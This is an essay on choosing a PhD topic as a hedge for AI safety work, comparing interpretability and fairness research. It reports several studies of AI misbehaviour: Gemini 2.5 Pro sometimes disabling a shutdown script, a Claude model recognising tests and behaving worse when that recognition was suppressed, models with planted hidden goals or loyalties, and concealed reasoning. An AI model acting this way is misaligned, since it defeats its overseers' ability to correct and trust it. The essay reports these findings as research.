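Kantamneni and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders find real concepts, probes built on their features should do well when data are scarce or messy. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling front-page headlines from others. They tested probes on each task with plenty of data, then with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. For eight tasks they also changed the inputs, for example by translating them into another language.

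To keep the comparison fair, they imagined a practitioner who tries five standard methods and picks whichever does best on validation data. They then added autoencoder probes to the options. With plenty of data, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding the probes didn't improve average performance when data was scarce or unbalanced either. For wrong labels and changed inputs, validation data would mislead the practitioner, so they compared autoencoder probes directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

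Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, went further and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. On three common tests, the partly random versions did about as well as fully trained ones:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features look | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's behaviour through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

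On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. A student could therefore spend a year improving reconstruction without getting better at finding the true features.

Google DeepMind had reached a similar conclusion about its own work, and announced in March 2025 that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. In December, Nanda and colleagues explained a broader move away from reverse-engineering. They had spent much of 2024 improving the autoencoders' trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but felt they had learned little about whether the method could do what they wanted. For each project, they now choose a "proxy task", a measurable test that stands in for a safety goal, and try the simplest methods first.

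The main example comes from Anthropic, whose tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour, but the model was good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with that recognition, a technique called steering, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. This is one of the clearest cases of interpretability helping with a core problem, though sparse autoencoders did no better at it than plain steering.

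In another case, Nanda's team needed no interpretability tools. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown did, it complied every time.

### Critics and defenders

Hendrycks had made a broader attack in May 2025, arguing that models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't forecast by tracking molecules. A large model's weights fill terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp would leave out the unusual cases in which accidents happen. He also listed methods that had raised hopes and then disappointed. One highlights the pixels that supposedly matter most to an image classifier, but the highlighted pixels barely changed when researchers randomized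 layers of the classifier.

Hendrycks's criticism of the search for complete explanations is persuasive. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model is hiding something has a narrower question and could answer it without a complete explanation. Hendrycks prefers representation engineering, a method he helped develop that finds and adjusts patterns spread across many neurons. It still involves studying what a model computes internally, so a student could accept most of his criticism and write her thesis on probes.

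The ambitious programme still has defenders. Nanda and colleagues still think autoencoders are good at finding things nobody was looking for, and they don't rule out that reverse-engineering could work with more time. One commenter on their post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would change the world, and that demanding a path to impact steers people away from work like theirs. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that judging every method against simple baselines favours methods that improve the metric, whether or not they help anyone understand the model better.

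Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire makes a more optimistic case in a 26,000-word post, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises from MIT Technology Review. Cammarata went back to a neuron that responds to both cars and cats, a standard example of how muddled networks are, and concluded that it detects a V shape common to both. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. A simple explanation for one neuron in an old image classifier doesn't settle the matter, but many more such explanations would considerably weaken Hendrycks's argument.

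### Audits with planted objectives

The best evidence for interpretability comes from audits. In 2025 researchers gave a model a hidden aim of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. They challenged four teams to work out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned this game into a benchmark of 56 models with planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. Most of the models rarely admit to these behaviours. An AI agent investigates each model and makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any is right. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58 per cent with the best tool. That tool had a helper model write many opening passages for the target to continue, and did not examine the target's internals.

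Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but made a difference in some cases. On one model biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 runs without them, eight with them, and 15 with the helper-written passages. On average, interpretability tools made the agent slightly worse at auditing the models trained hardest not to confess, which are probably the closest to a model that is trying to hide something.

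A newer method has done better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, so it doesn't require correct descriptions, which would be hard to obtain.

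Anthropic used the method before it released Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. Anyone with access could check the training data, so the finding doesn't depend on trusting the descriptions. Agents with the tool were also better than other agents at finding the cause of the hidden aim from the 2025 game, and could do so without seeing the data that had caused it.

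The descriptions can be false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well the autoencoders could pick out a true account of an activation. They picked it in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations, but in only 56 to 64 per cent of comparisons with fluent accounts that contained a few false claims, where chance is 50 per cent. Training rewards descriptions that distinguish one activation from another, and a description can do that while getting an important detail wrong. In a monitor for scheming, that detail might be whether the model intends to carry out a plan or is only considering it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims but found that long training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

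Karvonen and colleagues studied model behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, an open Google model, Gemma, misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts. They asked an AI agent to predict, with and without interpretability tools, whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and a question-answering tool called an activation oracle did not improve its predictions.

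Three of the inventors of natural language autoencoders worked on that study, so hostility to the method can't explain the result. The result may be weak evidence about scheming, though, because Gemma wasn't hiding anything and the agent could often guess the cause from the conversation. Examining a model's internals should help most when the model conceals its reasons, since the conversation would then contain fewer clues.

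Concealed reasoning is also becoming a more practical concern. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Over the past year, Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from mainly seeking a full account of how models work to research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

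### Friction with older research on language

Many of these methods were in use before the safety community took them up. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who study language models, trace probes and single-neuron analysis in language research back to about 2016 and 2017. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models, to distinguish it from the pixel-highlighting methods that Hendrycks criticises. When his followers moved to language, researchers there were already asking similar questions.

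Newcomers to interpretability often didn't know that earlier researchers had already developed their methods. Until the middle of 2023, the newcomers published mostly on blogs and forums, and established researchers complained that they were reinventing old tools. For instance, Neel Nanda's guide to the field credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also reports the newcomers' view that their detailed accounts of mechanisms provided deeper insight.

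By 2018, language researchers had found that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and they developed stricter controls in response. Eight years later, Korznikov and colleagues applied much the same lesson by making a comparison with random autoencoders. A student who knew the older literature could have run that check in 2023.

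Saphra and Wiegreffe describe four meanings of "mechanistic". The narrowest is explaining a model's output by causes inside it, and the broadest covers any interpretability research. They attribute the change in meaning partly to incentives: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The pizza refers to student societies that discuss existential risk over meals. A language researcher who adopts the label attracts students, a student who adopts it finds a lively community, and a funder worried about AI finds more people to support. None of these benefits depends on whether the methods work, so the topic could stay popular for some time after the evidence turned against it.

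### A five-year thesis on a two-year method

As a career hedge, interpretability has an advantage over most adjacent topics because both safety researchers and the wider machine learning community value it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) was written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and several safety non-profits. There is commercial interest too. The Information reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, expects interpretability to have uses outside safety, such as explaining decisions when the law requires a company to do so and showing biologists what a model has learned about proteins.

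Because interpretability is popular, a student who chooses it as a safe career option will also find it harder to stand out among the many others doing the same. Rob Wiblin, introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda, says that mechanistic interpretability has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Applications to MATS, a training programme through which many of them enter the field, have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer.

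A student also risks tying her thesis to a method that goes out of fashion. Suppose she started in September 2023, a month before Anthropic published the paper that did most to popularise sparse autoencoders, and wrote her thesis on them. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority 18 months after she started, when she would still have had more than four years left at the median pace for an American doctorate.

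Her work would still have had some value. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) was still reporting new kinds of sparse autoencoder in June, and negative results can also build a researcher's reputation. Kantamneni went on to help lead Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders, and Engels helped set Google DeepMind's new direction. But Nanda co-wrote their critical paper, so they were better connected than most students.

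Saphra and Wiegreffe warn that safety researchers may eventually abandon mechanistic interpretability, taking some generous funding with them. They expect others to continue the work because people will want to understand opaque models whatever they think about extinction risk. A student could then fall back on the natural language processing community if she had read and cited its work and submitted papers to its conferences, but she would be less protected if she had published only for safety researchers.

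Some interpretability methods stay in use for longer than a PhD takes. Probes have lasted about a decade so far, and Google now builds them for Gemini. It is hard to know in advance which methods will last, so a student could organise her thesis around a question instead. She might ask whether anyone can tell from a model's activations that it is withholding something it knows, and try prompting, a probe, a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on the same models. If one of the four fell out of use in her third year, one chapter would be dated but the thesis would still be worthwhile.

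## Fairness research

Fairness research belongs mainly to AI ethics, the study of how AI systems harm people and groups, while interpretability belongs to both the safety community and the wider field. Many people in AI ethics reject the idea that their subject is adjacent to a more important one. A student who chooses fairness as a hedge may later have to move between research communities, which an interpretability student would not have to do.

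### Definitions that conflict

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans for two groups of 100 applicants. In group A, 60 applicants would repay, and in group B, 30 would.

Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. Equalised odds requires it to approve the same share of the people who would repay in each group, and the same share of the people who would default. Suppose the model approves 80 per cent of repayers and 20 per cent of defaulters in both groups:

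| Group | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Approval rate | Share of approved applicants who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 56% | 86% |
| B | 24 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 38% | 63% |

Equalised odds holds here, but demographic parity fails. The bank could satisfy demographic parity by approving 50 people from each group. But even if it knew exactly who would repay, it would then have to turn down 10 repayers in group A and lend to 20 defaulters in group B, which breaks equalised odds.

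Let p be the share of a group who would repay, t the approval rate among repayers and f the approval rate among defaulters. The group's overall approval rate is pt + (1 − p)f. If two groups have the same t and f but different p, their overall approval rates match only when t = f, which means the model picks borrowers no better than chance.

Another problem, shown in the last column of the table, is that approval means something different in each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied this for models that give each person a probability. They set three conditions: scores should be calibrated within each group, repayers should have the same average score in both groups, and defaulters should also have the same average score in both groups. The last two are a version of equalised odds for scores.

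All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate, which here is the share who would repay. The reason takes two lines. Calibrated scores average p across a group, so if repayers average y and defaulters average x,

p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, and therefore x = (1 − y) · p/(1 − p).

Two groups with different values of p can share the same x and y only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that all three conditions can approximately hold only if one of the two exceptions approximately holds. The result applies to human judges as much as to software.

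"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" explains a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Critics found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both sides could be right, and a somewhat better model would not have resolved the conflict. Somebody has to decide which fairness condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately offer no advice on that.

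### What a fairness thesis would prepare her for

Alignment researchers face a similar decision when they try to train a model to be "harmless". They have to turn a contested word into something they can measure, and two reasonable measures may conflict. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) quotes a technically trained student whose own work had assumed that a definition of bad output already existed: "the really hard part is actually defining what is a bad output". A student who has worked through the loan example will at least expect these difficulties.

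There is some evidence that AI ethics and AI safety research meet in work on moral reasoning and reward modelling, where a typical question is whose values a reward model should learn. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers and found 59 that seriously connected the concerns of both fields. About 31 per cent of those 59 dealt with moral reasoning and 25 per cent with reward modelling, against roughly 10 per cent each among papers that did not engage with the other field.

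None of the 59 fairness papers dealt with adversarial robustness, and only the safety papers covered monitoring a model's written reasoning. Fairness research therefore looks like decent preparation for deciding what values a model should have, but much weaker preparation for detecting whether it is deceptive.

Auditing is a more practical link. Silva and Oduro found that 4.9 per cent of ethics papers used audits, against 0.4 per cent of safety papers, so a student who can audit a system would bring a skill that few safety papers use. But an auditor who tests a hiring model with pairs of identical CVs under different names can usually assume that the model treats them like any other CVs. A scheming model might recognise the test, so to audit one she would have to learn from robustness researchers.

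A PhD student in fairness research might never learn to audit. Auditing was the main subject of only 178 of the 4,226 ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's collection, and anti-discrimination and rights law was the main subject of 18. A student who spent three years proving theorems about fair classifiers would learn little about auditing or this law.

That also weakens the claim that fairness trains people to write rules for companies. Critch argues that fairness methods make regulation feasible, but a student could help develop those methods without ever reading a regulation. The companies' rules also tend to cover subjects other than fairness. Silva and Oduro report that most AI companies' frameworks for severe risk, which set out when a company must act, contain no trigger for discriminatory harm. The exceptions include Nvidia's, which sends cases of unlawful discrimination at scale to an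 independent ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes.

### How far apart the communities are

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, first posted in December 2025, Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure the separation between the two fields. From 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they kept 6,442 that matched a keyword list and that a language model classified as mainly about safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. They labelled authors the same way, based on their papers, then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

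On the main measure, 83.1 per cent of links join two safety authors or two ethics authors. If authors had paired up at random, about half of the links would. Safety authors had 73.5 per cent of their links with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2 per cent of theirs with other ethics authors.

Those three percentages match exactly if the calculation leaves out authors with a mixed record, who make up 51 per cent of the network. The 83 per cent would then describe only authors who had stayed on one side. But an author could count as mixed because of a single interpretability abstract that mentions transparency, since "interpretability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list. The true separation is probably lower than the headline figure, though still considerable.

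Roytburg and Miller also counted the pairs of authors connected by a chain of up to five co-authorships. These were 23.6 per cent of safety pairs, 16.9 per cent of pairs with one author from each field, and 15.0 per cent of ethics pairs. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. The ethics community seems to be loosely connected, which accounts for some of the apparent gap between the fields.

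The people who connect safety and ethics research are mostly those with the most co-authors. The best-connected 1 per cent, about 46 people, lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people. Yet when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1 per cent still lay on 52.9 per cent of the paths. Most of that dependence therefore comes from a few very prolific collaborators, whom many fields have. A fairness student who wants to move into safety later would do well to write a paper with one of them.

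Co-authorship doesn't show how much one side respects the other's work. The survey by Bo and colleagues gives slightly better evidence, although it asked about studies with human participants, not fairness. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than sociotechnical and governance researchers, and saw less advantage in human studies than sociotechnical researchers did. One interviewee in a theory group avoided such studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as women's work.

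On a scale from 0 to 4, though, respondents gave career impact an average rating of only 0.93 as a barrier to human research. Many of them came from a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so the survey may understate the problem. Technical researchers might also accept a fairness paper with a good theorem more readily than one based on interviews.

A safety student moving into ethics would sometimes meet open opposition. Among ethics papers that mention safety, 5.5 per cent reject its framing outright, while only 0.9 per cent of safety papers that mention ethics reject the ethics framing. Indifference is far more common, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class 95.4 per cent of all the papers as "disengagement", which they describe as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields. That description is too harsh, because their method detects only whether a paper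 engages with the other field, and a paper on fair lending has no particular reason to discuss scheming.

Some researchers work on both fairness and safety. Atoosa Kasirzadeh co-wrote a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks for FAccT, a leading ethics conference, and later wrote about existential risk. Shalaleh Rismani has worked on the social harms of algorithms and on applying safety engineering to machine learning. Both helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They seem to have found common ground in classifying and managing risks, which is quite different from studying fairness metrics or scheming.

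Two careers are too few to show how easy the move is. Roytburg and Miller have released their data, so someone could sort each mixed author's papers by date and count how many of these authors began in fairness and later published on safety.

### The objection to calling fairness adjacent

Many researchers see discrimination as one of the central harms of AI, one that is happening now, and study it for its own sake. Silva and Oduro go further and argue that anti-Blackness is itself catastrophic.

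Silva and Oduro build on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West took the white, bourgeois man as its model of the human and treated Black and Indigenous people as less than human. This idea helped justify slavery and colonialism. Silva and Oduro think AI safety has inherited this way of thinking, and that its leading figures treat some people's suffering as less important when they rank threats to "humanity" above discrimination, as Geoffrey Hinton has done.

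They support this with the finding that none of their 2,182 safety papers names Black communities in its abstract. That result comes partly from their classification rules, which put most work on social bias in language models in the ethics class. The rules have less effect on another finding, that only three of 254 papers focused on race describe the harm in the vocabulary of safety. Several of the others report that toxicity filters and alignment training harm speakers of African American English. Because safety measures cause this harm, it should concern safety researchers however they define their field.

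Someone can accept that racism has caused catastrophes and still doubt that biased software will cause another. People who prioritize extinction risk also point out that extinction is irreversible, whereas a court or a later government can still stop a biased lender. Silva and Oduro cite work that traces the safety movement's ideas to eugenics. That history might explain a blind spot, but it isn't evidence about whether a model will scheme.

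Which topics count as core and which as adjacent depends on judgements that no experiment has settled, such as how likely a loss of control is and how to weigh people who might die in the future against people whom a hospital's algorithm is failing today. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely could reasonably call fairness the core problem and scheming the adjacent one.

*AI Safety for Everyone*, also by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, makes a milder case. They argue that equating safety with existential risk shuts researchers out, misleads the public about what the field does, and gives people who doubt predictions of extinction a reason to resist safety measures in general. They still want research on existential risk to continue. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. They compare this work to safety in aviation and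 medicine.

Their review supports the case for fairness research less than its title suggests. They searched for papers using variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", and their eight types of risk don't include fairness. Searching for "robust" was also bound to find plenty of ordinary robustness research, so the results can't settle what the field's purpose should be.

*On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, a 2026 book chapter, is more optimistic about the two communities. It blames their conflict mostly on misunderstandings and urges both sides to unite against people who want to speed up AI development.

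### Fairness as a hedge in 2026

For a student who agrees with Silva and Oduro, the hedge would be a thesis on something more technical. Writing about fairness isn't a hedge for her, because she gives up nothing on her main goal. One student told Bo and colleagues about an advisor who wanted only to improve benchmarks and achieve artificial general intelligence. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the work look like an ordinary AI thesis.

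Fairness has become a less attractive hedge for a student who worries mainly about catastrophe. She would still have plenty of places to publish, since Silva and Oduro counted 1,213 ethics papers in 2025, up from 318 in 2020. But safety papers, which started from almost nothing, overtook ethics papers in 2025. In 2020 she might have chosen fairness because reviewers knew how to evaluate it. She can now get much of that benefit from a safety topic, and she won't have to change communities later.

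Like calibration, fairness still protects her against being wrong about the danger, provided she would be glad to have done the work anyway.

She could also choose a problem that needs both fields. Suppose a company's monitor estimates the chance that each account is using the company's model for crime, and that 2 per cent of accounts writing in one language are doing so, compared with 0.5 per cent in another. If the monitor is calibrated for both languages and gives criminals the same average score in each, then by the formula for x, innocent users of the first language get about four times the average score of innocent users of the second. The company could flag fewer innocent users of the first language by raising the threshold for that language, but criminals might then switch to it to avoid notice.

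A student could measure both effects on an open model, first as a fairness researcher and then as an attacker. Roytburg and Miller suggest a similar project, a shared benchmark that requires a model to both resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly.

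## What credibility an adjacent thesis buys

Suppose the student finishes her calibration thesis in 2032 and applies for a job studying scheming. She will have learned how to do research, published some papers and earned some standing with other academics. The employer will also want her to judge which problems matter for safety, and she could easily finish the degree without learning how.

### Research skill

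The essay *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, which mostly gives Adam Gleave's own views, is about training research leads, the people who come up with research ideas, throw out the weak ones and decide what to do when results come in. Gleave thinks AI safety is short of research leads, and that a PhD usually trains them better than independent research or an engineering job. He doesn't recommend the degree for most other roles.

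Gleave's argument depends on how often a student gets feedback. Testing an idea can easily take six months, so someone working alone can test about two a year. An experienced advisor can often tell straight away whether an idea is promising, so a student who brings one idea a week gets about 50 opinions a year, with the reasoning behind them. Gleave suggests learning to predict what several good researchers would say, and expects a student who does this to end up disagreeing with her advisor about some things.

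She can practise this on any topic, so Gleave thinks it is fine to begin with other people's ideas and projects unrelated to safety. After a year or two, he wants students to work mostly on their own ideas, chosen partly for their relevance to safety. His advice is a good argument for writing one calibration paper early in a PhD, but a much weaker argument for spending five years on calibration.

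A researcher who quit a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany cites slow feedback as a reason to avoid the degree. Projects take months or years, and students learn only long afterwards whether a conference accepted the paper or anyone used it. They may see their supervisor once a week, and the supervisor may not be an expert on their topic. A company or non-profit usually offers more frequent meetings and a team to learn from.

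Both sides seem to have the same weekly meeting in mind. Gleave thinks it's a lot of feedback because he compares it with working alone, while the researcher who quit compares it with a well-run team. They agree that a good mentor matters more than the type of institution. Gleave says an engineering job at a top safety non-profit probably beats a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety. The researcher who quit accepts that choosing projects and watching some of them fail builds research taste, which is hard to develop when a boss sets the agenda.

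The student will also have learned on small models, because universities can't afford to train the largest ones and outsiders rarely get to examine the internals of an unreleased model. This limits research on scheming more than research on calibration, since scheming may depend on abilities that small models lack. A company job wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because access varies within companies. Transformer reports that some employees say they have little more access than academics do.

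Neither side offers much data. Gleave had a great time at Berkeley, while the other researcher was unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed in the work's impact. Skill at designing experiments should carry over well. Someone who can design a fair experiment on calibration can learn to design one on scheming, though she will need time to learn which explanations to rule out.

### A publication record

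The researcher who quit thinks AI safety employers mostly don't care about degrees, but accepts that a PhD is one way to produce good work to show them. The degree itself is necessary to become a professor, adds credibility in AI governance and may help with promotion in some organisations.

Gleave says most research leads at AI companies seem to have PhDs, while critics of the degree point to leads who don't. Neither observation shows what effect the degree has. People who are good at research and enjoy it are more likely to start a PhD, so PhD holders would make up a large share of research leads even if the degree taught them nothing.

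Papers are useful to an employer partly because checking applicants takes so long. In the discussion of *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on an effective altruism forum, one commenter thought that interviews and work tests run by experts identify talent fairly well, but that few people had the expertise to run them and those people were very busy. Another participant reported that Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, considered a record of academic research the best available sign that someone would do well in AI safety research. The report is second-hand, but the view makes sense if Karnofsky had far more applicants than experts to assess them.

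Personal contacts also save time in hiring, perhaps more than papers do. Alex Altair, who had been choosing people for a new research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. A student who publishes three calibration papers but never meets anyone who works on scheming won't have that advantage.

Her papers would show that she can finish a project and defend it to reviewers, but they would be weaker evidence that she can tell a deceptive model from a mistaken one. If one paper tested her calibration method against a model that was trying to fool it, a team that studies scheming would have much more evidence of that skill.

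### Standing with other academics

Hendrycks, Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in September 2021. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research*, it was a roadmap covering four problems: withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering AI systems, and reducing the hazards of deploying them. In a later post, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that the paper was written for academics, many of whom would not have been open to a full discussion of existential risk. The post covers many of the same topics for people who already worry about extinction.

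One topic in the post is honest AI, which aims to make models state only what they hold to be true. Hendrycks and his co-author expected machine learning researchers to accept the topic readily if it was called "faithful outputs". Their own main reason for it was that a deceptive model could hide its plans until people could no longer stop it.

Both reasons can be sincere, and a student who worries about catastrophe can use the same approach to persuade an advisor. But a researcher who has heard only the academic reason might study cases where a model's explanation is wrong by accident, and never test models that have an incentive to lie. The student may also start choosing experiments to fit the reason she gives in public.

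Tact about safety was sensible in 2021. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered research on existential risk very fringe. Naomi Saphra likened their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion, but she now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science. Students therefore need an adjacent thesis less than they did five years ago to be taken seriously.

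Credibility with academics is still useful because AI safety's isolation from academia has hurt the field. According to Transformer, safety researchers built their own network of non-profits, training programmes and forums, with much of the money coming from a small circle of donors. This let them work quickly, but their ideas got less outside scrutiny, research clustered around a few topics, and the field lost some of the trust that people place in academic science. The community Transformer was criticising includes the magazine's own main funder, Coefficient Giving, which is one of those donors.

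One group of critics compared research on AI scheming with the ape language studies of 50 years ago, in which researchers read too much into what the animals did. They noted that a small, overlapping set of people who already expected very powerful AI soon had written most of the scheming papers. The critics took scheming seriously and wanted stronger evidence for it.

A calibration researcher could help provide that. Suppose a model deceives its overseer in 3 of 60 runs when it has a motive, and in 1 of 60 when it has none. If the motive made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still turn up about 62 per cent of the time, so the threefold difference is weak evidence that the motive matters. Someone who has spent years studying uncertainty should notice this immediately and ask for more runs.

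A student who earns a reputation in an adjacent field won't have the same standing everywhere. The AI Alignment Forum, where many safety researchers post, admits members who have earned the trust of existing ones, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. A well-known calibration researcher might have to start there as a newcomer. Academics who respect her calibration work may also be sceptical of her first paper on scheming.

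Keeping academic respect can also limit what a student works on. One commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* complained that the need to publish steers researchers towards current systems and subproblems they can solve quickly. The post's author replied that some distortion would be better than the field's inability to measure much progress. That was a reasonable reply to researchers without agreed problems, but it is less reassuring for a student who can choose from 60 good calibration benchmarks and always find another to improve.

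### Judgement about what matters for safety

Gleave and the researcher who quit disagree about the PhD but agree that it teaches students very little about whether their research matters. Gleave makes an exception for departments where other people care about alignment, since students there practice arguing about it. The researcher who quit found that many academics first asked whether an idea would make a popular, publishable paper.

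Judgement about which problems to choose is hard to learn, partly because the student may never know whether her work made a catastrophe less likely, even though she will know within months whether her add-on is calibrated. She has to learn from other people's objections, and her advisor may have no opinion on the subject. A long series of successful calibration papers could make this worse by convincing her that she has been choosing good problems.

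Stephen Casper told Effective Thesis that knowing which questions to work on may be the most important part of research and the easiest to overlook. He saw no straightforward way to practise it. Writing a survey of interpretability helped him most, which meant reading a great deal and working out what was missing. A calibration student could similarly survey how calibration might fail on a deceptive model, and might get the survey published too.

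Working at an AI company gives people better information about which problems are urgent. The researcher who quit thinks academics too often invent a problem and then convince themselves it's important. But a former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. Researchers avoided some projects because they didn't expect permission to publish the results.

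### Four careers

Dan Hendrycks briefly pursued something close to a deliberate hedge. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, he recalls wanting to write one paper "before I get into the safety stuff" to show that he could do research. In the first week of his first internship, he came up with GELU, a smooth function that controls how strongly a neuron passes on its signal. He has worked on safety ever since.

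The Singapore Conference on AI's profile *Dr Dan Hendrycks* credits Hendrycks with the main baseline for out-of-distribution detection and a benchmark for robustness. After his PhD at Berkeley, he founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. He later became safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, and he told TIME that his graduate research on safety had helped him get the position. In his case, topics that many people would call adjacent were good preparation for safety roles.

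Awkwardly, the GELU paper he wrote as a hedge, to establish himself, probably did more for capabilities than most people's capabilities research does. GELU and a close variant became standard in leading language models, and the paper was still his most cited at the time of the interview.

Nicholas Carlini moved much later. On his home page, *Nicholas Carlini*, he describes his work as between machine learning and computer security, mostly on attacks. After finishing his Berkeley PhD in 2018, he joined Google Brain, which later merged into Google DeepMind. Carlini (2025) explains in *Career Update* that he left after seven years to continue his work on adversarial machine learning at Anthropic. MATS's *Nicholas Carlini* now lists his mentoring areas as control, model organisms, red-teaming, and scheming and deception.

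Willison, in a post titled *Career Update*, quotes Carlini as saying that AI would put everyone's safety and security at risk unless there was a lot of progress soon. Carlini was also frustrated by obstacles to publishing at Google DeepMind. It is unclear whether he worried about catastrophe when he chose his thesis topic. His career is good evidence that skill at attacking models carries over to core safety problems, but he may have been studying what interested him rather than hedging.

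Gleave worked on adversarial robustness and interpretability, also did his PhD at Berkeley, and spent time at Google DeepMind. He founded FAR.AI, whose researchers built the adversary that beat KataGo. He recalls that people in the AI safety community were often surprised to learn he was doing a PhD, so he was already in touch with that community as a student, and concern about catastrophic risk probably motivated him early on.

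Casper was motivated by safety even earlier. By the second year of his PhD at MIT, he had worked on technical safety for more than four years. His undergraduate thesis, on training one AI agent to make another fail, partly followed up earlier safety research. Much of his work looks like ordinary adversarial machine learning, but he never had to switch to safety because he chose his projects with safety in mind from the beginning.

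At least two of the four, and probably three, were thinking about safety before they finished their PhDs. None of them fits the plan of working on something else for five years and then turning to catastrophic risk. The three who have moved on to senior roles all studied at Berkeley, where Stuart Russell founded a centre for safe AI in 2016, so the people around them may have mattered as much as their topics.

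These careers are easy to find because they went well. Suppose that 100 worried students had written robustness theses and planned to change topic later. If only five had done so and become well known, their biographies would read the same as if 80 had. The others might be working happily on search engines, still planning to move next year, or no longer worried, and they probably wouldn't be interviewed about not having switched.

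A fairer test would start with a list made before the outcomes were known, such as the list of Open Philanthropy fellows. Ten of the 25 fellows in the 2018 to 2020 classes described work on adjacent topics, and most of those ten should have finished their PhDs by now. Looking them all up would take an afternoon. The results would still be little evidence about weaker applicants, because Open Philanthropy chose students with excellent academic records.

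### What it costs to change topic

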